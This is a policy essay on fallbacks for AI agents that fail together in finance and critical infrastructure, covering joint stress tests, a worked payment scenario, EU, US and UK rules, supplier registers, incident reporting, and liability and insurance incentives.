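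Simulations like these can show which conditions lead agents to herd, but they can't show how often those conditions will arise in real markets, and they don't test a fallback. They are more useful for choosing which joint failures to test and for trying market halts that would be too risky with real investors.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups, and that shared technologies and suppliers are tying financial firms more closely together. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. The committee also sees a risk that agents will move deposits faster, leaving less time to respond. An impact tolerance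 of several hours would be too long for a bank that could lose much of its funding in one hour.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will add a scenario on frontier AI (the most capable models) to its operational resilience test in 2027. The test is voluntary, and the Bank invites systemically important firms in rotation. It has not used earlier rounds mainly to pass or fail individual firms. In the 2024 round, for example, participants modelled hypothetical disruptions and discussed their responses in workshops, which puts that round near the bottom of the ladder.

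The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls for more weight on disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through technology suppliers, which suggests where testing may go next. It also raises the possibility of a "stand-in facility" to provide a minimum level of service for the most critical functions. If firms shared such a facility, it would have the same weakness as a shared pool of staff, so a test would have to send every firm's urgent work to it on the same day.

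### Tests of attacks and tests of failures

Much of the current testing is understandably about cyber attacks. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. But practising for an attack only partly prepares staff for a defective model. After an attack, they look for the intruder, isolate the affected systems and restore clean copies. If the model is defective, there is no intruder to find and a clean copy has the same defect.

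| Exercise | Status in early December 2026 | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| G7 financial authorities | Held in May | Cyber incident across borders |
| Cyber Europe | Held in June | Attacks on rail and shipping networks |
| UK financial industry simulation | Held in October | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Bank of England resilience test, 2026 | Under way, with findings due in summer 2027 | Disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers |
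| UK financial authorities | Planned for December | Simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI |
| Bank of England resilience test, 2027 | Planned | Frontier AI, mainly as a source of cyber incidents |
| Bank of England's next system-wide market scenario | Undecided | AI turmoil is one option |

The attack exercises are large and becoming more frequent. Cyber Europe involved around 5,000 experts over two days (Digital Watch, *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks*), and the G7 has adopted a strategy to hold its exercises more often (Bank of Canada, 2026). The market scenario in the last row is much less certain, because *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites anonymous sources, one of whom said the Bank had made no decision.

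None of the published descriptions mentions an AI model's supplier failing or many agents giving wrong answers together. The two cloud scenarios come closest, because a cloud outage can stop both agents and their fallbacks. The 2027 test could still include a model failure, since its outline refers to AI-related operational disruption as well as attacks. Adding one would be much cheaper than organising a separate exercise.

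### A scenario for a shared model

Suppose 20 payment companies each use agents to match invoices to suppliers and pay them, and all the agents run on the same model. Each company makes 6,000 payments an hour, of which 5%, or 300, are on its protected list. The exercise uses the pass mark suggested above. The organisers run it on copies of the companies' systems, and the staff know the date but not what fault to expect.

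| Time | Event | What staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The model starts matching 2% of invoices to the wrong supplier, with a plausible reason each time | Nothing unusual |
| 10:40 | One company notices misdirected payments and reports them to the model's supplier | Nothing unusual at the other 19 |
| 12:00 | The supplier withdraws the model | Every request fails |
| 12:05 | The second supplier limits new traffic to 6,000 payments an hour in total | Some requests succeed |
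| 16:00 | The first supplier offers a corrected model | A notice with few details |

The deadline for each payment depends on when the customer requested it, not on when the model disappeared. The company must put right a protected payment that went astray at 10:05 by 14:05, so a company that notices nothing until noon has already used almost half the time. Each company should have to show:

- when it noticed the errors, and how
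- who stopped the agents, and how long that took
- how it found the misdirected payments and recovered the money
- how it kept protected payments going after noon
- what it checked before it accepted the corrected model.

Noticing the errors takes preparation. A company could mix in invoices whose correct match it already knows. If it checks 30 an hour, it has about a 70% chance of seeing even one error before noon. With 300 an hour, it has a 95% chance within the first half-hour. (This assumes that the model gets the known invoices wrong as often as the others.)

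By noon, a company that hasn't noticed the problem has sent 240 payments to the wrong place, about 12 of them protected. To find those 12, it has to recheck all 600 protected payments made since 10:00. At ten minutes per payment, that takes 50 people two hours. The company also needs 50 people to make new protected payments, so a reserve of 50 is half the size it needs. A reserve sized only for the outage would be too small because the rechecking covers payments from the two hours when the agents were still running.

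The second supplier could cover the shortfall. Each company plans to send it 1,200 payments an hour and would succeed if it tested this alone. When all 20 companies try at once, they request capacity for 24,000 an hour, but the supplier accepts only 6,000. If it serves them in order of arrival, five companies get their full 1,200 and 15 get nothing. If it divides the capacity equally, each company gets 300 an hour, exactly enough for its protected payments, and the company's 50 staff are free to recheck the earlier payments.

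Only a joint exercise can show which of these happens. It can also show whether the warning at 10:40 reaches the other 19 companies. If they all stopped their agents then, each would avoid about 160 misdirected payments. Organisers can also watch whether companies cut their connections to each other out of caution. The Bank's 2024 test found that firms needed to understand disconnection better so that services could continue. A joint exercise might reveal that several companies rely on the same contractors, or that all 20 paid the same wrong supplier, who has now withdrawn the money.

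The exercise is much less informative if the two model suppliers do not take part. Regulators may have to rely on the suppliers' goodwill unless the government has designated them critical third parties, which puts them under direct supervision.

### Predictable tests, secret results and harm to customers

Firms can learn to pass a test without becoming safer, particularly if the scenario hardly changes. Even an inventive testing programme can miss the failure that later occurs. Facebook had for years run drills that took parts of its network offline, but it had never simulated losing the backbone that connects its data centres. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected that backbone, and Facebook's services were down for about six hours.

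Regulators can make tests harder to rehearse by drawing the failed component at random from a checklist of components that an agent and its fallback might share. A firm that doesn't know whether it will lose its model, its login service or its network has to prepare for all of them. Random selection makes results harder to compare from year to year, so part of each test should stay the same. The PRA also expects firms to test some scenarios in which they anticipate exceeding their tolerance, which helps to show where a fallback breaks.

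Secrecy is a harder problem. A public list of a bank's weaknesses would help attackers, and firms may hide faults if they expect bad publicity. But if test results stay secret, customers and other firms can't learn from them. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reports that a federal exercise in October 2023 exposed siloed thinking and too little attention to what happens when services fail. The government published its report on the exercise in July 2024, after several delays.

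Authorities can publish test results faster and more fully. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) came out within about six months of an exercise with more than 2,200 participants, and the Bank of England publishes the general findings of its resilience tests. For AI agents, a regulator could publish the scenario, the number of firms that passed and the most common reasons for failure, then release technical details once firms have fixed the faults. It should also publish how many firms declined to take part, because firms that expect to do badly have the most reason to avoid a voluntary test.

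Live tests can do serious harm. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of a fallback, which was to use a slowing turbine to power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The operators had disabled safety systems and continued the test while the reactor was unstable, and the reactor's design made this far more dangerous. AI deployers can avoid these mistakes by leaving other safeguards on during a test and agreeing in advance when to abandon it. The PRA tells firms that testing should not create a material risk of disruption and that they should assess that risk before they use live systems.

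A small live test usually harms customers much less than an untested fallback. Suppose a company that handles 6,000 cases an hour sends 5% of them to its fallback for one hour a month, and the fallback gets an extra 2% of those wrong. That causes about 72 more errors a year. A two-hour joint failure once in ten years interrupts 12,000 cases, or 1,200 a year on average. If an error and an interruption do equal harm, the tests are worthwhile if they prevent more than 6% of the interruptions.

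Companies will naturally schedule live tests for quiet hours, when a fallback has the least work to do. They can make up for this by recording the requests from their busiest hour and replaying them on copies of the systems, with the staff who would be on duty.

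## Legal duties on deployers and their shared suppliers

The Bank of England's resilience test is voluntary, and a bank usually has no power to make the developer of its model take part. Legal duties could require both banks and developers to participate. So far, AI laws mostly regulate one system or developer at a time and require few fallbacks. Financial law is much more demanding, and in the EU and the UK it applies directly to some suppliers that many firms share. But it does not cover hospitals or robotaxi companies.

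### The redundancy clause in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Most of these are in a list of sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Credit scoring of individuals is on the list, so the lender's chatbots would probably be high-risk. An agent that pays a company's invoices probably would not be, and driverless cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules. The Act does not define AI agents, but ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the Commission considers them fully covered.

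The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Their developers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when something is wrong. A system that stops safely would fit that description even if a thousand others stopped at the same moment and nobody could do their work.

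Article 15 doesn't require anyone to work out how many systems could fail together, or how much of their work the backup could handle. The Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the right training and authority, but it doesn't specify how many people. A lender with 1,000 chatbots and 20 well-trained clerks could comply with both provisions.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market by the first date need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if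 they are not modified. A private lender that installs its chatbots in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 for years, unless switching to a new model counts as a substantial modification.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which matters for utilities because their AI is high-risk mainly when it serves a safety function. Orrick explains that software used only for efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. Whether an agent that schedules repairs at a water company counts could depend on how long it fails and how many others fail with it. An hour's outage would do little harm, but people may lose clean water if these agents stop for a week at every water company in a region. A regulator that considered only short failures of individual agents would exempt all of them.

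The delay does leave time to specify what Article 15 means in practice. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the Commission's proposal changed when Articles 9 to 15 would apply but not what they require. Companies can show compliance by following European technical standards, which could be much more specific than the Act. A standard might require the developer to state which components the backup shares with the main system and how many simultaneous failures the backup can handle. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, already devotes a section of its robustness guide to redundancy and backup plans. A standard would be quicker than new legislation, but it would still bind mainly the developer, who does not know how many clerks the lender has on duty.

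### State frontier laws and Singapore's framework

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of the most capable models. Singapore's government published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026, but it is voluntary.

| Law or framework | Whom it addresses | What it requires or recommends | Capacity for joint failure |
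|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Resilience, possibly with a backup | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
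| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations that deploy agents | Limited permissions, human approval at important steps, testing and monitoring | Not recommended as a standard |

None of the four would require the lender to add to its twenty clerks. Legislators wrote the state laws in response to a different fear. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An ordinary outage that stopped the agents at every hospital in the state would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

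Legislators could still build on these laws, which already set out where developers must send reports and by when. Adding a category of incident for defects or withdrawals that interrupt many deployers would take little extra work. New York is well placed to use such reports because its new AI office is inside the state's financial regulator, which also supervises how banks manage their suppliers.

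### How financial law reaches shared suppliers

DORA, the EU law that requires exit plans, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the register must also list the main subcontractors behind it. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. They then consider how much disruption each supplier's failure would cause, how important the firms relying on it are, and how easily those firms could replace it.

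The authorities have designated 19 suppliers as critical, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The list, published in November 2025, includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and the data-centre company Equinix. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

For each designated supplier, one of the authorities becomes the lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. The supplier may decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. A supplier that refuses to provide information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

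The UK has a similar system but has used it more sparingly. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, generally on the advice of the financial regulators. It can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In principle, the UK can designate any kind of supplier, while DORA covers only technology companies.

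According to Morrison Foerster, the four companies must follow rules on governance, risk management, their own supply chains, cyber resilience, changes to their systems, and the handling and reporting of incidents, as well as six Fundamental Rules, which include acting prudently and cooperating openly with regulators. If a company breaks the rules, regulators can criticise it publicly, impose conditions on its services or stop it from serving financial firms. A threat to ban Amazon is hard to take seriously, because a ban could disrupt hundreds of firms at once. Fines would be easier to use, but Morrison Foerster does not list them among the regulators' powers.

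Designating a supplier does not relieve its customers of their duties. The FCA stresses that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans, and that designation is not the same as authorisation. Regulators can press Amazon to make outages rarer and shorter, but they cannot make it train a bank's clerks to take over when its services fail.

### Why no AI developer is on the UK list

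In January 2026, the UK's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The four companies on the FCA's list were included as cloud and technology providers. Three of them belong to groups that also develop their own AI models, but none is mainly a model developer. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the committee welcomed the designations and said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance expands. Lewis Silkin expects more designations.

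There is a reasonable case for waiting, because the legal test concerns threats to the whole financial system and few UK firms let agents act with little human involvement. A developer could fairly argue that the country's payments would continue without its model.

But the regulators also lack the information to tell when this stops being true. UK firms will have to keep registers of their material suppliers and submit them every year, but only from 18 March 2027, after the committee's deadline. Even then, a register may show only that a bank buys from Amazon Web Services, which sells access to models from several developers, and not which of those models the bank uses.

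Regulators could fill part of this gap now through the designated cloud companies. Because these companies have to manage risks in their own supply chains, regulators could ask each one which models its financial customers use for important services and what would happen if a developer withdrew one. But a cloud company can't repair a defective model, so regulators will eventually need to deal with the developer directly. It would be sensible to start when there is evidence that one model supports, say, a tenth of a critical service such as payments.

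Direct oversight would not have prevented the loss of Fable 5 in June 2026, because a British regulator cannot overrule an American export order. It might have made the withdrawal less chaotic by requiring the developer to have a way to notify critical customers first.

### Proposals for US critical infrastructure

Outside finance, deployers of agents have few comparable duties. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, utilities and transport companies to have continuity plans, but it mainly concerns cybersecurity. In the United States, deployers' duties depend largely on whether their industry is one of the 16 officially recognised critical infrastructure sectors, each of which has a lead federal agency.

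Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* proposes adding AI to them. The advocacy group defines the AI sector broadly, from chip factories and data centres to model developers and the platforms that deliver their services. It wants the President to:

- name a lead agency that would work with the industry on security and resilience standards
- identify "systemically important entities", the companies whose failure would do the most damage
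- require AI companies to report incidents under a 2022 law on cyber incidents
- direct the intelligence agencies to assess threats to the sector and share them with companies where the law allows.

Americans for Responsible Innovation uses a four-part test from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Under the test, a critical sector is a coherent group of systems whose disruption would be debilitating, whose existing rules are inadequate, and which government coordination would help. In 2024, the White House decided not to add two other candidates, space and the bioeconomy. The group argues that AI has a stronger case because no existing regulator can handle its risks and because threats such as poisoned training data have no parallel in other sectors.

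That answers officials' objection to a bioeconomy sector, which was that its risks were not distinctive enough. It is a weaker answer to their objection to a space sector, which they rejected partly because space systems were already so embedded in other sectors. This is at least as true of AI. A hospital's scheduling agent arguably belongs to health care, whose regulators know which appointments cannot wait. It is also unclear which agency would lead. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the proposal favours CISA for cybersecurity, but that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy.

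The proposal is mainly about attacks on AI companies. It does discuss correlated failures, citing a warning from the US standards institute NIST about many important decisions depending on the same model, and notes that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. But it would not require deployers to keep a fallback. The reporting law it relies on covers cyber incidents, so a defective model that nobody tampered with might not be reportable. The most useful part for fallbacks is the list of systemically important entities, which could work like the financial designations.

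*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), an agenda published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, focuses on infrastructure operators. Its authors compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s and have struggled to secure since. They expect AI to gradually replace human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They consider their remedies urgent for that reason, and because fixing problems will become much more expensive once AI is built into power and water systems. They address the agenda to federal and state governments and to businesses, and favour practices that have already worked for other risky technologies.

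The argument about timing is persuasive for decisions that are hard to undo, such as dismissing the last people who can run a water plant by hand or removing its manual controls. It is weaker for software settings, which a company can change in a week. Lawmakers who accept the argument could start by barring operators from removing a working manual fallback until they have tested a replacement.

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, also calls for making operational resilience a central objective of US AI security policy. It makes 18 recommendations and draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It mostly covers attackers who use AI against industrial equipment, so it supports resilience in general more than any particular rule on agents.

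### Deciding who must keep a fallback

The easiest way to limit a legal duty is by company size. Regulators can easily check turnover and staff numbers, and small companies avoid the paperwork. The EU already relaxes parts of the AI Act for smaller firms. According to Orrick, the Omnibus extended some of this relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million.

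How critical a task is makes a better starting point for legal duties than the deployer's size, which is a poor guide to what happens when agents fail together. A software company with 12 employees might run the agent that assigns ambulances in ten counties, while a retailer with 20,000 employees might use agents only to write product descriptions. If a task is on its sector's protected list, the deployer needs a fallback for it, whatever the deployer's size.

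A threshold based on each company's share of a service can miss a risk that many small companies share through one supplier. Suppose a region has 200 pharmacies of equal size, and 120 of them use one vendor's agent to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. Each pharmacy has 0.5% of the market, so a rule for companies with more than 5% would cover none of them, even though a single defect in the agent could affect 60% of the region's prescriptions.

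Only the vendor can see its customers' combined share, because it knows who they are. A law could apply the 5% threshold to the combined share of everyone who uses the same product or model, and require the vendor to tell the regulator when that share crosses the threshold. Each pharmacy would then need only a basic fallback, such as a reference book and a pharmacist who knows how to use it, while the vendor would have to show how it prevents one fault from reaching all 120 pharmacies at once.

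Regulators could also reduce the duty for deployers that let their agents do less. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for limited autonomy for AI in physical infrastructure because crises can go beyond anything in its training. A water company whose agent only recommends valve settings, and whose staff still set the valves, needs a smaller fallback than one whose agent sets them itself. The company would have to show that its staff make the decisions rather than just approve the agent's recommendations.

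### Results, methods and the division of duties

A rule for deployers can specify a result, as the UK's impact tolerances do, or a method, as the requirement that a clearing house keep a second site does. Article 15 of the EU AI Act does neither, because "as resilient as possible" is not a measurable result and backups are optional.

Outcome rules suit large deployers, who can choose the cheapest way to keep urgent work going and adapt as models improve. They are harder for a clinic with eight employees, which has nobody to model a joint failure and would probably prefer instructions. They also depend on testing, because a company can promise to restore payments within four hours without knowing whether it can. Prescribed methods are easier to follow and inspect, but they become outdated. For example, a law written in 2023 might reasonably have required a second model from a different vendor,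 but experiments since then suggest that this does little to prevent joint failures.

A regulator can combine the two. It could set the required result for each protected task and publish a few simple arrangements it will accept from small deployers. For a clinic, one such arrangement might be a printed list of the next three days' appointments, a telephone that works without the clinic's network, and two employees who practise booking by hand every quarter. The clinic could do something else if it showed that this achieved the same result. The regulator would need to review the accepted arrangements every year or two, or they would become outdated as well.

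Who should carry out each duty depends mostly on who has the information and control it requires.

| Duty | Who is best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify urgent tasks and keep enough people for them | Deployer | It knows its customers and their deadlines |
| Disclose which model and cloud a product runs on | Agent vendor | Deployers often cannot see past their direct supplier |
| Warn every customer about a defect | Model developer | It can see the same fault at many deployers |
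| State how much extra work it could take in a joint failure | Model developer and cloud provider | They control the computing capacity |
| Add up how many deployers share a component | Regulator | Competitors won't show one another their suppliers |

Some of these duties could be left to contracts, but a small deployer has little bargaining power. A clinic that asks a large software company which model its product uses may get no answer, or one that becomes false when the company changes models. A legal duty to disclose gives the clinic information that a large bank could get by negotiating.

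Placing all the responsibility on suppliers would not work, though it would be simpler. The supplier cannot know that one of the clinic's 300 appointments is for a patient who needs dialysis tomorrow. Placing all of it on deployers, as most financial rules did until recently, leaves nobody to deal with a weakness they all share.

### A register that includes fallbacks

Supplier registers show what each firm uses in normal operation. To prepare for joint failures, regulators also need to know what each firm will fall back on. The hypothetical example below shows five banks that handle all of a country's payments.

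| Bank | Share of payments | Agent's vendor | Model underneath | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Vendor 1 | Model X | Model Y |
| B | 25% | Vendor 2 | Model X | Model Y |
| C | 20% | Vendor 3 | Model Y | Model X |
| D | 15% | Vendor 4 | Model X | Rule-based program |
| E | 10% | Vendor 5 | Model Z | Model Y |

The model column shows that 70% of payments depend on Model X. A register of direct suppliers alone would miss this, and the market would look healthy, because it would list five vendors, none with more than 30% of payments. The last column shows that if Model X fails, banks A and B will both move to Model Y. Model Y's share of the country's payments would then jump from 20% to 75%, and it may not have the capacity.

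Suppose regulators also record where the models run and find that X and Y are in the same cloud region. If that region fails, banks A, B and C lose their agents and their fallbacks together, and 75% of payments stop. Bank D can carry on with its rule-based program if that program runs elsewhere, and bank E keeps its agent. Inspectors who examined each bank separately might have passed all five.

The register for agents would therefore need at least six entries for each protected task: the vendor, the model and version, the cloud region, the login service, the fallback, and how much work the fallback can take. Most of these are on the checklist a deployer would use to compare an agent with its fallback, so a deployer that has completed the checklist would have little to add.

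Keeping the register current is harder. The UK registers will be annual, so a bank that changed its model in April might not tell the regulator until the following March. By then, several other banks might have made the same change. A deployer could report within two weeks any change to the model, region or fallback behind a protected task, and leave everything else for the annual return. If vendors had to supply the entries in a standard digital form, much of this reporting could be automatic.

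### Reporting joint failures

Incident rules usually have a threshold so that regulators don't receive a report of every minor fault. When each company applies the threshold separately, a large joint failure can go unreported. Suppose 400 clinics use the same booking agent, and a fault loses 25 appointments at each. If clinics must report only incidents that affect 100 or more patients, none of them has to report the fault, even though it lost 10,000 appointments in total.

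The vendor should have to report any fault that affects more than a set number of deployers, even if the harm at each is small. Regulators could give the incident a reference number for deployers to use in their own reports. Without one, officials might count a single fault at 400 clinics as 400 minor events, or several unrelated faults on the same day as one large event.

The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting duty than the state laws, but it would also miss many joint failures. It covers serious incidents such as deaths, but it covers disruption to critical infrastructure only if the disruption is serious and irreversible. A two-hour halt in card payments is neither fatal nor irreversible. Banks would probably have to report the halt under DORA, which covers major technology incidents, but a delivery company whose agents stopped for the same reason would not.

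Reports often go to different authorities too. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office will supervise a system and receive its incident reports when the same company develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, as Orrick explains. Reports of a fault in that company's own agents would then reach one authority, even if the agents worked in 20 countries. But if a second company builds an agent on the developer's model, its reports will usually go to national authorities, and somebody will have to combine them.

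A useful report would include what failed, how many agents were in service, how many stopped or gave wrong results, which component they shared, and whether the fallback worked. Reports should also cover successful fallbacks, at least for failures that affected many deployers. If regulators hear only about cases where fallbacks failed, they can't tell whether fallbacks fail one time in two or one time in 50.

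Reports could be due in two stages. A short notice within a few hours would let the regulator warn other deployers, which is urgent when agents are still running and making mistakes. A full account could follow a month later. Companies will hesitate to report quickly if the first notice can be used against them, so regulators could promise not to punish honest errors in it.

### Small firms, large suppliers and secrecy

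A valid objection is that these duties would take up a larger share of small firms' time, because much of the work is the same for every firm. If listing urgent tasks, completing the register and running one drill took 90 hours a year, and each employee worked 1,800 hours, the work would take 1% of total working time at a company with five employees and 0.001% at one with 5,000. Even if the larger company's systems made the job ten times longer, it would take only 0.01%.

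Limiting the duty to protected tasks would exempt most small firms. The rest would get their register entries from their vendors and could use one of the accepted arrangements, which might cut the 90 hours to 20 or 30. The remaining cost would fall on small firms, such as pharmacies and clinics, that already face a lot of other regulation. Exempting them would be a mistake if they all use the same agent, but the government could reasonably help them pay.

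A second worry is that supplier duties would strengthen the companies that are already too important. If oversight cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a supplier with sales of $10 billion but 10% from one with sales of $50 million. If the smaller supplier left the market, deployers would have one fewer alternative and the monoculture would get worse. Customers might also treat designation as a mark of quality and move to designated suppliers, even though the FCA says oversight covers only the resilience of certain services.

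Applying the heavier duties only to suppliers above a set share of a critical service avoids most of the first problem. A new developer would face them only once it had become important, when it should be able to afford them. It may also limit its growth to stay below the threshold. That would be a drawback in most markets, but here it would leave some work for competitors and so increase diversity. The concern about reputation is harder to remove, because a bank's purchasing department could still treat designation as an endorsement, even though the UK rules forbid designated suppliers from implying that regulators endorse them.

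Dependency maps are dangerous if they leak. An attacker who saw the table of five banks would learn that one cloud region is a better target than any of the banks. Governments do not always keep such information safe. In January 2024, intruders broke into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they took any data, but the incident raises doubts about proposals to give the agency a central role in AI security.

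Regulators can limit the damage from a breach by collecting less. They need to know which region a bank uses, but not its network addresses or passwords. They can keep company names and technical entries in separate databases, and publish only totals, such as the share of payments that depends on the most common model. A determined intruder could still combine the two databases. But attackers can already learn a good deal from job advertisements, press releases and the software itself. Regulators and deployers often don't have the information, so not collecting it would mainly hide the weak points from the people who could fix them.

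The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how often agents will fail together, so the duties might cost more than the failures they prevent. This is a good reason to phase them in. Registers and incident reports can come first, because they are fairly cheap and would show how often joint failures happen. Requirements to keep staff or computing capacity in reserve are expensive, so legislators could at first limit them to tasks where a single joint failure could kill people or stop wage payments. If the reports showed after three or four years that fallbacks nearly always worked, legislators would have grounds to drop some of the requirements.

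## Paying for fallbacks through liability, insurance, capital and capacity payments

Legal duties can force a firm to keep a fallback. Governments can also try to make fallbacks worth buying, which they often aren't now. Suppose a fallback costs a firm £1 million a year and prevents a joint failure that would otherwise happen once in 50 years on average. The failure would cost the firm £20 million and other people £100 million.

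| Average per year | The firm alone | Everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | £0.4 million | £2.4 million |
| Cost of the fallback | £1 million | £1 million |
| Result | Loses £0.6 million | Gain £1.4 million |

The firm does not buy the fallback, although society would be better off if it did. A manager who expects to stay for five years has even less reason to buy it, because the chance of a failure in that time is only about one in ten. An incentive must be worth at least £0.6 million a year to the firm to change its decision.

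### Liability for other people's losses

If the law made the firm compensate everyone it harmed, the fallback would save the firm £2.4 million a year on average, so the firm would buy it. Partial compensation could also be enough, because the fallback breaks even once the firm expects to pay £30 million of the other £100 million.

But a firm cannot pay more than it has. If this one is worth £40 million, a failure costs it at most £40 million, so the fallback saves it only £0.8 million a year. A larger company can get similar protection by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Losses from a joint failure can also exceed what even a large supplier could pay. Parametrix, a company that insures against technology outages, estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's revenue in the financial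 year before the update was about $3.1 billion.

Liability also gives each company less reason to pay for a fallback when several share the blame. Suppose courts would divide the £100 million equally between the deployer, the agent's vendor, the model developer and the cloud provider. The fallback would then save the deployer £0.9 million a year and each of the others £0.5 million. None would pay £1 million for it alone, though together they would save £2.4 million. They could agree to split the cost, but first they would have to agree on who was likely to be at fault.

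A court can avoid this by letting victims claim the full amount from any one of the companies, which then recovers the other companies' shares from them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes this approach to defective products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business that has only lost income cannot use it.

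Lost income can also be hard to recover under ordinary negligence law. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case reported in 1973, contractors cut the power cable to a factory. The court made them pay for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not for the profit lost on work the factory could not start while the power was off. A shop that loses a day's sales because a payment company's agents stop could face the same rule, unless it has a contract with that company.

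Liability will probably work best where one solvent company causes an injury, as when a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance. It works much less well for thousands of modest financial losses on the same day, which many joint failures would cause.

### Refunds in service contracts

A deployer can ask its suppliers to include compensation for outages in the contract, but the standard refunds are tiny compared with the possible losses. Under Amazon's usual terms for rented servers, a customer whose service is down for one full day in a month gets back 30% of that month's bill. If the firm in the example pays £50,000 a month, it receives £15,000 towards a loss of £20 million.

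Contracts often cap other claims too. Delta Air Lines estimated that the CrowdStrike update cost it about $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued, and in 2025 a Georgia court allowed its gross negligence claim to proceed.

Bigger refunds would give suppliers more reason to prevent outages. They would also make each supplier an insurer that owes all its customers money on the same day, and it would have to charge for that risk. A regulator could still ask for a moderate increase, such as a refund of three months' fees when a failure interrupts urgent work. This would cover little of each customer's loss, but the total would be a significant cost for a supplier with thousands of customers.

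### Insurance when everyone claims at once

Insurance can help with both problems in liability law, because an insurer has money to pay victims and can charge firms with good fallbacks a lower premium. Suppose an insurer covers the firm's own £20 million loss and its liability for the other £100 million. If the insurer cuts the premium by £2.4 million a year for a fallback that works, the firm will buy the fallback. If the insurer cannot tell good fallbacks from bad ones and charges everyone the same, the firm has no reason to buy one, since the insurer bears the loss either way.

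Joint failures are also expensive to insure. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 2% chance a year of a £1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it pays an average of £20 million a year, and £35 million is enough in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If all the claims come from one model that fails once in 50 years, the average is still £20 million a year, but the insurer needs £1 billion in the year of the failure. If investors want 6% a year for putting £1 billion at risk, the insurer has to collect another £60 million a year, and each customer's premium rises from £20,000 to £80,000.

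Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, described this danger in a March 2026 white paper. It warned that losses from a flawed AI model could spread quickly across industries and countries, and that existing methods model such losses poorly (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). It also expects that a serious flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders, according to The Royal Gazette. Zurich's study with the University of St. Gallen raised the same concern about claims, according to Business Quarter.

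Many insurers may be covering AI losses unintentionally, because most policies neither include nor exclude them. The industry calls this "silent AI". Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) cites a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. The figure counts professionals whose clients had at least one loss, so it does not show how common or how large the losses are.

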